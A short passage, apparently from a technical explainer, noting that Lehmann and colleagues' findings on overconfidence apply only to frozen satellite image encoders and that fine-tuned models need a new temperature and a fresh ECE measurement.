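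These results don't show how fine-tuning affects calibration. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings as well as the classifier, so a satellite encoder whose embeddings hardly change with cloud when frozen may become more sensitive to it. Lehmann and colleagues therefore limit their findings on overconfidence to frozen encoders. A developer who fine-tunes one of these models needs to fit a new temperature and measure ECE again.
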